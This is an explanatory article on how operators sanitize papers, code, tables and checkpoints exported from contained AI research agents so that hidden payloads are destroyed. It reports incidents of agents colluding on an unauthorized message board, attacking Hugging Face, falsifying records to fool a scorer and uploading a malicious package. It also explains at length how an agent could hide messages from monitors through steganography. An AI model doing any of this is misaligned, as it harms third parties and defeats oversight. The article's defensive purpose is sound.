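# Sanitizing artifacts exported from contained AI research agents

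## Contained research agents and what can be hidden in their work

An AI research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, writes and runs code, analyses the results and writes them up with little human help. A contained agent does this in a computing environment where everything it sends out must pass through one controlled exit. Its operators contain it because a capable agent with open internet access could leak secrets, break into other systems or work unseen with other AI systems. But some of the research has to leave the environment to be useful to anyone outside, and a paper, program or trained model can contain things that the people who use it do not notice. Sanitizing means transforming every piece of outgoing work to destroy any hidden content, whether or not anyone has found it.

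### The sealed environment and its exit

Research agents differ in how much of the research process they automate. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), covers all of it in four phases. It builds an archive of research directions within a subfield the user names, runs experiments, writes a paper in the style of a machine learning conference, and runs the paper through an automated reviewer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists several narrower systems, including Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, which only revises the training code of one small model in a short loop and scores each trial automatically.

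Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* describes such an agent as a loop between three computers. An inference server holds the model and generates text. A scaffold server keeps the agent's working memory, sends it to the inference server and checks the reply for actions, such as an edit to a file or a command to run. An execution server runs the code and returns the output, which the scaffold adds to the memory before the next round. In the fuller version of this layout, both the scaffold and the execution server can reach the internet. To seal the environment, the operators replace those connections with a single exit. The agent leaves finished work in a queue, a sanitizer on a machine that the agent cannot alter makes a transformed copy, and only the copy goes out.

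Contained agents still need material from outside, since research code depends on public software and often on public data. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, ran test and training workloads in isolated containers, one per run. OpenAI says in a technical report that these containers drew software packages from an internal mirror and, for some tasks, web pages from a centrally controlled cache. Later that year the company replaced live internet access in the training of its most advanced models with a stored copy of web content, according to Lowyat.NET's report *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. In October around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called on developers to go further and, as a first step, air-gap advanced models by disconnecting them from outside networks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for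 international body to oversee advanced AI*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has questioned whether the added security would justify having to station research teams at the data centres.

An artifact is any piece of work that leaves the environment. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes automated research stage by stage, and most stages produce something to export: code and experimental results, then tables, diagrams and plots, then the manuscript. Datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) are also artifacts. Both people and software use these artifacts. Language models summarize papers and review code, compilers and interpreters turn programs into running processes, training runs take in datasets, and other researchers load checkpoints and train them further.

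### Payloads, with and without a confederate

A payload is anything in an artifact that the agent put there for a purpose other than the stated one and that the human recipients would not notice. The payload can be the agent's choice between several legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings, which can carry a message without any added content. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for a secure operating system for AI agents, lists this choice among the channels it cannot fully close.

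Some payloads need an outside accomplice, which can be a person, program or AI that knows how to read the payload, or can work it out, and acts on it. Others work on unsuspecting recipients.

| What the payload does | What acts on it outside | Confederate needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries data out, such as a password or part of a model | A person or program that decodes it | Yes |
| Carries a message to other AI instances | An AI system that recognizes the message | Yes |
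| Instructs a model that reads the artifact | Any model that takes the text for a command | No |
| Runs as code | Any computer that runs the program or opens the file | No |
| Changes a model trained on the artifact | The training run | No |
| Misleads the reader with a false finding | People who believe it | No |

Payloads that run as code have already done damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces a break-in at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, to a dataset that ran code on its machines when they processed it. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) recounts a separate case in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, during a test in an environment mistakenly left connected to the internet, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. The package reached 15 systems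 before it was removed. In both cases, the victims' machines handled the dataset or package as they would any other, without the victims' consent. Instructions to a model work in a similar way. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats them as the primary threat to AI coding tools. Someone plants text in a repository, and the coding agent that reads it obeys as if its own user had written it.

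Whether a payload needs a confederate matters because most sanitizers work by cutting capacity, the largest number of bits that an agent can send reliably through an artifact. Data meant for a confederate has to sit in details that the honest reader does not care about, such as the choice between two synonyms, so a sanitizer can destroy the data by replacing those details. But a false finding is part of the content that the honest reader wants, and a faithful paraphrase of the paper will keep it. A command to a model can also survive rewording, and a harmful function still does harm after someone renames its variables. Some sanitizers do remove such payloads incidentally, for instance when a trusted model (an AI system, usually weaker than the contained agent, that its operators are confident will not cooperate with it) writes a fresh program without copying the harmful lines. That depends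 on the method, however, and low capacity is not evidence that a sanitizer removes these payloads.

The cases are less distinct than they appear in the table. A backdoor is behaviour of a program or model that appears only on a trigger known to whoever planted it. It takes effect without help, but someone may first have to supply the trigger. A dataset that changes the model trained on it could, in principle, turn that model into a confederate even if none existed before.

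### Confinement, prisoners and wardens

The problem of letting results out of a program without letting secrets out is more than fifty years old. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data that the program's owner must not learn. But the owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in it. Lampson thought that suitably restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

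One such measure is masking. The customer computes the bill from published specifications, and the service may only accept or refuse the job, so it cannot influence the bill's wording or amount. Where masking is too burdensome, Lampson proposes bounding the channel's capacity and accepting some leakage.

In the confinement problem, the contained agent corresponds to the service, its operators to the customer, a confederate to the owner, and the artifact to the bill. Masking is difficult here because it relies on the customer being able to work out the bill herself, and operators who could work out the paper for themselves would not need the agent. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers a customer in the same position, who can tell only that a bill looks roughly plausible. She can only calculate an upper limit on the leak, by multiplying the estimated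 capacity of the channel by the number of messages that pass through it.

Schroeder de Witt's main point is that such a limit on bits need not limit harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging fact rather than some random fragment of the data. An agent that reasons about how its accomplice would use the information can use its few bits to convey the most damaging fact, such as whether a named person has a certain diagnosis. According to Schroeder de Witt, low capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if the sender does not act strategically, the sender and receiver lack the common knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to convey even that fact. The argument is conceptual and rests on no experiment. Cutting capacity still protects much as Lampson supposed when harm grows with the volume of the leak, as it would with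 the theft of a large model's weights.

Lampson also distinguished between a service that injures its customer by leaking and one that fails to do what its owner advertised. This distinction applies well to contained research agents. Bad work leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. If operators export a false finding, someone may expose the error by failing to reproduce it, but if they export a hidden message, they may never learn of it. They therefore have to guard against hidden messages before they know whether any exist.

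A decade after Lampson, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced the prisoners' problem, which became the standard story in the study of hidden messages. Two prisoners want to plan an escape by letter. The warden reads every letter and will stop the correspondence at the first sign of a secret, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) explain the story's background in *On The Limits of Steganography*. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to consider what else the other's equipment might send hidden in an approved report. Operators who receive a results table from an agent they do not trust face much the same problem.

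A passive warden inspects each letter and either lets it through or stops it, while an active warden alters the letters. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* takes the American postal censors of the Second World War as the model of an active warden. They shifted the hands of watches in the mail, replaced loose stamps and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The new wording meant the same thing to an honest reader, but the reply suggests that the choice of word had been the hidden message.

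Inspection, the passive warden's job, cannot replace sanitizing, the active warden's job, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a capable agent can hide messages that no feasible test will find. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents' outgoing traffic that relies on the same difference. Its standardizing and noise-adding steps destroy a channel's capacity whatever encoding the agent uses, so nobody has to identify the encoding first. Inspection is still useful because operators who find a payload learn something about their agent that a sanitizer would have erased. This is a reason to keep the untransformed original inside the environment and examine it there.

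An active warden does not always win either. Anderson gives two conditions under which one can block a hidden channel completely: the warden must understand the medium at least as well as the prisoners do, and the hidden information must separate cleanly from the open information. Otherwise a prisoner can scatter the message under a secret key, and the warden can only slow it down. The first condition is hard to meet when sanitizing with a trusted model, since that model is usually weaker than the contained agent. Whether the second holds depends on the type of artifact. Fisk and colleagues (2002), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, chose network protocols for their warden because a protocol defines objectively what each field means, while images have no such definitions. They also gave a name to the least fidelity that the legitimate user requires, which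 the warden must preserve. Research artifacts range from source code, which has exact rules, to prose, which has hardly any. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), which applies the active warden to text written by language models, calls for testing how rewriting affects both hidden messages and the meaning of honest ones.

An artifact can also be dangerous with nothing hidden in it. For example, a paper might openly explain how to break a widely used security system, and a sanitizer that works correctly will leave that explanation intact. People have to read such work and decide separately whether to release it.

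### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

For AI agents, most of this was theory until the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including a research model it did not intend to release, by asking agents to exploit flaws in real software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

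The board began without a prearranged code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), unauthorized communication often started when one agent left a note or file in an outside system, usually as an aid to its own memory, and other agents found it. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. The practice was not entirely new to them, since the research model had gone through training while an earlier board was in use. Even so, a confederate need not exist when an artifact is exported, because any AI instance that later reads the artifact might become one.

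OpenAI staff saw signs of the problem well before they understood it. The first note dates from May 12, and an internal team noticed message-board activity later that month. OpenAI reports that on June 27 responders traced an alert to the board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the shared service that carried the messages, which accidentally wiped the board, but the agents had a new one by July 8. The company began to shut the evaluation down only after another alert on July 19. Some of the records were also unreliable. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, though all the cases they saw were small trials.

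This incident is good evidence that current agents will use a channel they come across and cooperate through it at scale, but much weaker evidence that they would, or could, hide a message in a conference paper. The messages went through shared infrastructure, not through exported papers or code, and the published samples are mostly readable English. Where agents wrote about tampering with their records, their stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people.

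Experts disagree about the remedy. Yann LeCun, who did not sign the scientists' letter, attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls a sole focus on securing test environments a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months. Even if LeCun is right and better engineering closes every unintended way out, the export channel will stay open because operators want the agents' work.

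### A running example

Suppose a contained agent has found a new training method that brings a small language model to its usual accuracy with a fifth less computation. It asks to export four artifacts. The first is a paper of about 6,000 words that explains the method and why it should work. The second is 2,000 lines of Python code that others can run to train a model this way. The third is a table of results that compares five methods on four benchmarks at three model sizes, 60 numbers in all. The fourth is a checkpoint of a model trained with the method, which contains a billion numbers at 16 bits each, or two gigabytes.

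Researchers will read the paper, and so will the language models that help them keep up with the literature, so it could carry messages and instructions as well as false claims. The code will run on other people's machines, with whatever access those machines allow. The table is small and leaves little room for a hidden message, but the decision to adopt the method will rest largely on it, so a few invented numbers there could do more damage than a long message elsewhere. The checkpoint is much larger than the other three, and no person can read it. Other teams will build on it and use its outputs to train further models, and it may have a backdoor that none of the 60 numbers reveals.

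## How much an artifact can hide

File size alone is a poor guide to how much an agent can hide in the four artifacts of the running example, which range from a table of 60 numbers to a two-gigabyte checkpoint. However long the file is, the agent can hide a message only in details that the recipient doesn't need or can't check. Even a short file can hold several bits if the recipient doesn't care how the agent arranged its contents.

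### Free choices

A free choice is a point where several versions of an artifact would serve the recipient equally well. If there are V such versions, and a confederate knows which message each one stands for, the agent's choice can carry up to log₂ V bits. Two interchangeable wordings carry one bit, and four carry two. When choices are independent, the numbers of versions multiply and the bits add. A paper with 20 places that each allow four wordings has 4²⁰ versions, about a trillion, so it can carry 40 bits. That is enough for five characters of plain text, or a little under a third of a 128-bit cryptographic key.

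Order carries information in the same way. An author can arrange ten items in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so the choice of order can encode log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits. In the running example, the agent could arrange the results table's five methods and four benchmarks in 120 × 24 = 2,880 ways, enough to encode about 11.5 bits without changing any numbers.

Honest work also involves many free choices. In an example from Anderson and Petitcolas, a mapmaker drawing a small map from a larger one has to choose, more or less arbitrarily, which details of a coastline to keep. Programmers who wrote system software by hand had to choose an order for saving and restoring a processor's registers, and IBM used such habits in court against pirates who had copied its code. Counting only synonyms and lists also understates the total, because a writer can hide about one bit in each sentence by redrafting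 those that do not fit the message. At 25 words a sentence, that adds 240 bits in the 6,000-word paper.

Anderson and Petitcolas also give an upper limit on how much an artifact can hide, which is the difference in size between its lossless and lossy compressed forms. The lossless form has to record which version the author picked, while the lossy form can keep only what the recipient needs, so the extra size comes from the author's free choices.

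An agent that wants to avoid notice can hide fewer than log₂ V bits in most choices, because that figure assumes it uses every version equally often. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) gives the exact shortfall, which is a measure of how far the actual frequencies are from equal. If honest authors use one wording nine times in ten and its alternative the rest of the time, an agent that keeps to those frequencies can hide 0.47 bits in the choice instead of 1. Choices may also depend on one another. A careful author who writes "dataset" as one word does so throughout, so 50 occurrences of it amount to a single choice.

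### What remains after sanitizing

Residual capacity is the capacity left after sanitizing, and information theory gives it an exact definition. Call the agent's message M and the sanitized copy Y. H(M) stands for the confederate's uncertainty about the message beforehand, in bits, and H(M | Y) for the uncertainty that remains after reading the copy. The difference is the mutual information:

I(M; Y) = H(M) − H(M | Y)

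If the message is one of 16 equally likely ones and the copy narrows it down to four, the uncertainty drops from four bits to two, so the mutual information, I(M; Y), is two bits. Residual capacity is the largest I(M; Y) over all encodings, which are the rules the agent might use to turn messages into acceptable artifacts. The definition uses the largest value because the operators do not know which encoding the agent will use.

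Sanitizing an artifact can never increase the mutual information between it and the hidden message. Cachin proves that applying a fixed rule to data from two sources cannot increase the relative entropy between them, which measures how different the sources are. Cachin uses this result to study detection, but it also applies here because mutual information is itself a relative entropy. It measures how far the actual joint distribution of message and artifact is from the one they would have if they were independent, and sanitizing cannot increase that distance. The same holds for a sanitizer that makes random changes, because its random numbers are another input unrelated to the message.

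The proof assumes that the sanitizer receives only the artifact from the agent. If a trusted model reads the agent's lab notes while rewriting the paper, information from the notes may end up in the paper, so the operators have to count the notes as part of the input.

Operators can sometimes put an upper limit on residual capacity by counting the sanitizer's possible outputs, even if they know nothing about the encodings. If a deterministic sanitizer can produce only K different outputs, it passes at most log₂ K bits, because the sanitized copy cannot contain more information about the message than it contains in total. In Lampson's masking, the service could only accept or refuse a job, so it had two outputs and passed at most one bit. A form with three fields, each with four settings, has 64 outputs and passes at most six bits. The count has to include everything a confederate can observe,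 such as refusals, file names and, if it varies, the time of release.

This limit covers honest content as well as payloads, so it is loose for any artifact with a lot of content. Suppose the sanitizer fixes the order of the rows and columns in the results table and rounds each of the 60 numbers, all between 0 and 100, to one decimal place. Each number can then take 1,001 values, so the limit is 598 bits, and honest results would use most of them. For a paper of 6,000 words, there are so many possible outputs that the limit is too high to be useful.

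### Fixing a choice or adding noise

If a sanitizer always exports the same version of a free choice, that choice has no capacity to hide information. For example, if the sanitizer always lists methods alphabetically, their order no longer depends on the agent. Adding noise is weaker. Suppose each place in an artifact can take either of two equally good versions, and the sanitizer switches the version with probability p. For this case, Wang and Moulin derive a capacity of 1 − h(p) bits per place in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the sanitizer made the switch.

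| Chance of a switch | Bits per place | Bits in 10,000 places |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 5,310 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 1,887 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 290 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 72 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

At 40 percent, the confederate still reads six places in ten correctly, compared with five for blind guessing, even though the artifact looks thoroughly scrambled. With an error-correcting code, that slight edge is enough to carry about 290 bits over 10,000 places, which is enough for two 128-bit keys. Close to 50 percent, capacity shrinks with the square of the distance from 50, so halving the distance cuts capacity to about a quarter. An agent with four times as many places can make up that loss.

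Fixing works better than noise only in the places it covers. A sanitizer that fixes 9,600 of 10,000 places and misses the other 400 leaves 400 bits. Applying 40 percent noise to all 10,000 places would leave fewer. An advantage of noise is that operators don't need to know which places carry the message, but they do need to know what kinds of place exist, since noise in the wording doesn't affect the order of a list.

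How the sanitizer randomizes also matters. It can switch the agent's choice in half the places, selected at random, or it can discard the agent's choice in every place and pick a new version by coin toss. The results look the same from outside, but an accomplice who later learned the sanitizer's random numbers could undo the switches and recover the whole message. Discarding the agent's choices leaves nothing to recover, even with the random numbers.

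Wang and Moulin model hiding a message as a game in which the sender picks the best encoding and the warden picks the most damaging alteration the rules permit. Their formulas show that a sender gains by writing the whole text. If the warden flips a fifth of the positions, a sender who hides a message in someone else's text, and may change no more than a tenth of it, gets about 0.06 bits per position through, compared with 0.28 for a sender who composes the text. The model treats text as a string of independent coin tosses, which is very different from prose, but a contained agent does write its own papers and so has the composer's advantage.

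### Requisite fidelity

*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* uses the term "requisite fidelity" for the least detail that an artifact must keep to be useful to its recipient. That minimum determines how much a sanitizer may change. Los Alamos National Laboratory described the resulting policy of degrading every possible carrier to that level in advance, because substantial damage may already have occurred by the time anyone reacts to a detected message.

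A warden can apply this policy to an image by adding as much noise as viewers will tolerate. Such noise would break a network packet or a program, so for those the warden has to set whatever the specification leaves open to a fixed value.

The fidelity an artifact needs also depends on who receives it. If repeated training runs differ by half a percentage point, a team choosing a method does not need the decimals in the results table. A team that wants to repeat a run exactly needs all of them, along with the random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. Any seed would have worked, so an agent that picks a 32-bit seed can choose all 32 bits freely, but the recipient then needs the exact seed it used. Operators can avoid this by assigning the seed before the run.

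In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford prove a theorem connecting fidelity and capacity. Their warden may replace each document with another, as long as the pair satisfies a rule about acceptable substitutions. Let δ be the largest share of innocent documents that any single replacement could stand in for. A hiding scheme that has to work for every kind of document can reliably send at most log₂(1/δ) bits per document. This limit is zero if one document could stand in for all the others, two bits if the largest share is a quarter, and about ten bits if it is a thousandth. They also construct a scheme that comes close to this limit, provided that sender and receiver share a secret key and the same program for generating innocent documents.

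Sorting a list or standardizing a file layout works because one arrangement could replace all the others, so δ is 1 for that choice. A whole paper is different because no single version could replace every paper an honest agent might have written.

### Messages carried by the meaning

Craver (1998), in *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*, called a channel supraliminal if the warden can see its information but cannot modify it. One example is the subject of a photograph, which survives a great deal of noise. Another, from Anderson and Petitcolas, is the places named in a short story and their order, which an editor could not change without reworking the plot.

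An agent can hide information in its research choices. Suppose 20 benchmarks are suitable for testing a new training method and the agent reports results on four. It could have picked any of 4,845 sets, so its selection can carry up to 12.2 bits. Faithfully paraphrasing the paper or sorting its results table leaves the same four benchmarks. The agent can also choose which side experiments to run and which of several promising questions to pursue. These choices carry far fewer bits than the wording of a long paper, but rewording the paper doesn't remove them.

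Craver wanted the channel for a narrower purpose, to help two prisoners who shared no secret key communicate despite an active warden. *Public Key Steganography* objects that Craver assumed the sender could produce a suitable cover for any message. That assumption holds for some media. In *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, Craver, Li and Yu built a channel from the random elements of animated backgrounds in a video-chat program, such as the positions of raindrops, and reached hundreds of bits per second. Everyone on the call can see the raindrops, but their exact positions don't matter to anyone. As with the random seed, operators can close such a channel by supplying the random values themselves.

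### Can residual capacity be zero?

The argument that sanitizing always leaves some capacity has three premises:

1. Useful content has to pass through the sanitizer.
2. The agent chooses which content to offer.
3. More than one choice would be acceptable.

If all three are true, the agent's choice among acceptable contents reaches the outside, where a confederate can read it.

An exported artifact has to carry useful content, but that content can hide a message only to the extent that the agent could have made it different. If the operators ask for the accuracy of a named method on a named benchmark and the agent reports the true figure, recipients learn about the method, but the agent has passed no hidden message to a confederate. If the agent can shift the figure by a tenth of a point unnoticed, it can use that shift to send a message, so the operators need some way to check the number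 or produce it themselves.

Operators can limit how much the agent chooses by fixing the question, benchmarks, seeds and layout before the work starts, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. In a test of a single hypothesis, this may leave only the answer open. Open-ended research is harder to constrain this way because operators use the agent for ideas they do not have.

The remaining premise is that several choices would be acceptable. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) states the consequence as a semantic lower bound. If a sender has M valid alternatives and the receiver can tell them apart, the choice leaks about log₂ M bits, however strictly the format is standardized. M alternatives cannot carry more than that, so the bound is also the maximum.

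Tailor designed a protocol for messages between AI agents that removes the sender's choice among valid messages. A small checking program admits a message only if it has the required format and comes with a proof that the sender derived it from permitted information by fixed rules. If several messages would be valid, a tie-break rule selects one using public random numbers. The sender must commit to these numbers, so it cannot keep drawing until it gets the message it wants. Under these conditions, Tailor proves that leakage cannot exceed the amount that passes through the restricted representation of the content plus declared allowances for side channels such as timing and tool use. The proof takes these allowances as given, so it does not cover undeclared channels.

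In Tailor's experiments, messages leaked more about the sender's hidden state when a task allowed more valid messages. Decoder advantage measures how much more often a trained decoder guesses that state correctly than the best blind guess would. In runs with small open models, it was 0.02 for summarizing and 0.04 for group decisions, but 0.35 for both planning and negotiation, where many different messages would work. Tailor also compared simpler defences. Paraphrasing lowered the average advantage only from 0.315 with no defence to 0.241, while a fixed form for messages lowered it to zero against the decoders tested.

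A tie-break rule needs a complete list of the valid alternatives. Such lists exist for the order of a table or the layout of a file, but in those cases the operators could simply fix one version. Nobody has a complete list of the research directions worth pursuing, and if the agent writes one, it keeps part of the choice. Suppose 100 directions would be acceptable. An agent that can pick any of them can hide log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits in its choice. If it must instead propose eight and a public lottery selects one, the lottery removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The other 3.6 bits remain because the agent decides which eight to propose, and removing them would require someone else to write the list.

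The argument therefore applies to open-ended research but not to narrow tasks with a fixed question and an answer that the operators can check. Even for open-ended research, it does not determine how much capacity is left. In the lottery example, less than four bits per project remain, compared with 240 in the unsanitized wording of one paper, though a few well-chosen bits can still do harm.

### Messages that inspection cannot find

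Cachin's theory shows that if operators leave some capacity open, there are limits to how reliably they can catch an agent that uses it. In the theory, a warden sees a document and must decide whether it came from the distribution of innocent documents or the distribution of documents with hidden messages. The relative entropy between the two distributions limits how well any test can do. A hiding scheme is perfectly secure when the relative entropy is zero, because the distributions are then identical and the warden can only guess. If the relative entropy is 0.1 bits, a warden who never accuses an innocent sender will still miss at least 93 percent of the hidden messages.

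Hopper and colleagues worked out when undetectable hiding is possible against a warden with realistic computing power. It requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie nearly all cryptography. It also requires a sender who can generate innocent documents at will, which few humans could do but a language model can do easily.

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) presented the first method that is perfectly secure for any known distribution of innocent documents. In tests on text from the language model GPT-2 and on machine-generated speech and images, the output differed from ordinary output by no more than rounding error. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the method's practical drawbacks include occasional errors in the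 received message and heavy computation. Researchers are still refining such schemes.

These results rest on conditions that operators can influence. The sender and receiver must share a secret key. The sender must also control how the program draws each word from the model's probabilities. In the layout that Redwood Research describes, the inference server generates the text, so an agent would have to run its own text generator, which operators can watch for. Cachin also cautions that the theory is only as good as its model of innocent messages. In theory, a stream of random bits can hide a message perfectly, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. This caution does not help the operators of a research agent much, because to learn what its innocent papers look like, they would need papers they could be sure were innocent.

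Perfect security in this sense protects a hidden message only from a warden who reads the text without altering it. In the method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, the receiver retraces the text word by word, and each step depends on all the words before it. If a sanitizer replaces one word near the beginning, the receiver's calculations are wrong from there on, so rewording can destroy a message that no inspection would have found.

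Editing the text may not destroy every undetectable message hidden in it. Wang and Moulin prove that a message can be perfectly undetectable and still survive a warden's changes, provided that the sender and receiver share a key and the warden can make only limited changes. Their proof is for text made of independent symbols, and Hopper and colleagues describe their own robust construction as most likely impractical.

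### Noise against a pair without a key

An active warden does much better against a sender and receiver who share no key. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) shows that the number of errors needed to derail such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover, the innocent material that carries the message. This limit comes from noise and is separate from the square-root law that Andrew Ker, Tomáš Filler and Jessica Fridrich had earlier found for wardens who only watch. Ignoring constant factors, about 100 changes would be enough in a cover of 10,000 places (1 percent), and about 1,000 in a cover of a million (0.1 percent).

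Surprisingly, spreading a message more thinly does not protect it, and Craver and colleagues explain why. Because there is no key, anyone can decode the message, so it has to look like random noise to escape notice. Ordinary error correction would give it away, because the warden would see that the bits form valid codewords. The sender instead has to pick at random among all the bit strings that decode to the intended message. When the strings are long, nearly all of them lie right at the boundary with strings that decode to something else, so changing one or two well-chosen bits is often enough to change the message. Li and Craver show that the square-root law holds even when the warden can only make changes at random.

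Light noise on every artifact could therefore keep a contained agent and a stranger outside from ever agreeing on a key. Craver and colleagues add that the noise has to be constant, because the pair can keep trying and need only one undamaged exchange. The law gives no protection once a key exists, because the sender can then use encryption to hide the error correction, and the noise only lowers the rate, as in the table of switching probabilities above. An agent might have received a key before it entered containment. If the confederate is a copy of the same model, anything in their identical weights that the operators cannot interpret might also serve as a key.

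The law also assumes that someone inspects the artifacts. If nobody does, an agent can use ordinary error correction, or plain English, as the agents on the OpenAI message board mostly did. Inspection and noise therefore work better together, because inspection forces the agent to make its messages look random, and noise easily breaks messages that look random.

Li and Craver take their result as a reason to doubt that supraliminal channels can exist, because even very robust channels become more vulnerable as covers get longer. This argument is weaker for messages hidden in research choices, because the law requires a warden who can introduce errors, and a sanitizer cannot change which four benchmarks the agent used without falsifying the paper. It could drop one of the four at random, but the reader would lose some information.

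### Testing a sanitizer with known encodings

One way to test a sanitizer is to hide messages in artifacts, sanitize the artifacts and measure how much a decoder recovers. The amount recovered is only a lower bound on residual capacity, because capacity is a maximum over all encodings and a test tries only a few. Even if the decoder recovers nothing, a different encoding or decoder might succeed.

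For this reason, Tailor treats measured decoder advantage as evidence, not proof. In one experiment, an adaptive attacker searched for better encodings. Its decoder never gained an advantage of more than 0.05, but the worst-case estimate of leakage was 2.585 bits, as much information as a free choice among six alternatives can convey.

Small leaks also take many samples to detect. By Tailor's rule of thumb, the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage being tested for. If testers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, detecting an advantage of 0.1 takes on the order of 300 messages, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 30,000. A test on a few dozen papers could therefore miss a leak that would eventually let a patient confederate read a message.

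Upper bounds have to come from reasoning about the sanitizer itself, either by counting its possible outputs or by proving that its exports do not depend on a given choice. These bounds can be far above the lower bounds that tests give. For the results table, sorted and rounded to one decimal place, a test that hides messages in the row order would recover zero bits, while counting outputs gives an upper bound of 598 bits. The true figure depends mainly on how far the agent could alter the numbers without being detected.

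## Reducing text, code and files to a standard form

Canonicalization extends the idea of fixing a free choice, such as always listing methods alphabetically, to a whole artifact. It maps all equivalent versions to one canonical form, so the exported copy does not depend on which version the agent picked. A canonicalizer is a function c that meets two conditions:

1. c(x) is equivalent to x, so it serves the recipient equally well.
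2. If x and y are equivalent, then c(x) = c(y).

When the second condition holds, the agent's choice among equivalent versions can carry no information. Many practical canonicalizers meet it only partly. If one still produces W different outputs from equivalent versions, that choice can carry up to log₂ W bits.

The two conditions also imply that a second pass changes nothing, because x and c(x) are equivalent and so have the same canonical form. Operators can use this to check the sanitizer by running a second, independently written canonicalizer on the outgoing copy and stopping the export if any byte changes.

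Deleting suspicious parts is a different technique from converting content to a standard form. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, lists the two separately in a catalogue of cyber defences, one as removing specific parts that may be malicious and the other as mechanically converting content from one format to another. Deletion depends on someone recognizing what is suspicious, and it cannot remove a message carried, for example, by the order of a list, because there is no separate part to delete. The two techniques sometimes overlap, as when stripping invisible characters from a text also canonicalizes it, since texts that differ only in those characters come out identical.

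Unlike adding noise, canonicalization doesn't leave a confederate even a slight advantage in recovering a hidden message, but it needs an exact rule for which versions count as equivalent. Such rules are easy to write for spacing and much harder to write for programs.

### From characters to compiled programs

Many characters have more than one encoding. In Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's scripts, é can be one character or a plain e followed by a combining accent. Unicode also has characters that take up no visible space, and letters from different alphabets that look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic o. A sanitizer can choose one encoding for each visible character and reduce every run of spaces to one. If the agent can put either one or two spaces between words, spacing alone can hold about 6,000 hidden bits in the 6,000-word paper, 25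 times as many as redrafted sentences can. Replacing look-alike letters requires more care in research than in office email, because a bibliography may contain Russian names. It is safer to replace them only in words that mix alphabets.

A Word document or PDF also contains data that readers never see, such as save times, remnants of earlier edits and the order in which the file stores its parts. Converting the file to plain text discards all of this. A trusted machine can then typeset a new PDF from the text with its own template. Structured data also needs its named fields sorted, which doesn't affect programs that read them by name.

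For source code, the sanitizer can parse the program into a syntax tree, which records the operations and how they nest, but not the spacing. Printing the tree in a fixed style therefore removes every choice of layout. Python's standard library can do both steps. This process also removes comments and redundant brackets, and writes 1e-3 and 0.001 the same way. Ordinary formatters remove less because they are designed to suit programmers. Black, a popular Python formatter, keeps comments and some of the author's blank lines.

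Variable names and the order of independent statements are harder to standardize. A sanitizer can rename variables with numbers in order of first appearance, and it can sort statements that don't depend on one another. These two steps interfere, because the numbering depends on the order of the statements and an alphabetical sort depends on the names. The sanitizer can avoid most of this interference by blanking out the names, sorting the statements by structure, and then numbering the variables. The resulting code is harder for people to read, because a descriptive name like "learning_rate" becomes something like "v17".

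A compiled program, the version a processor runs, allows many more free choices that no reader would notice. Operators can avoid sanitizing it by exporting the source code and compiling it on their own machine. The compiled program then contains no hidden information that wasn't already in the source.

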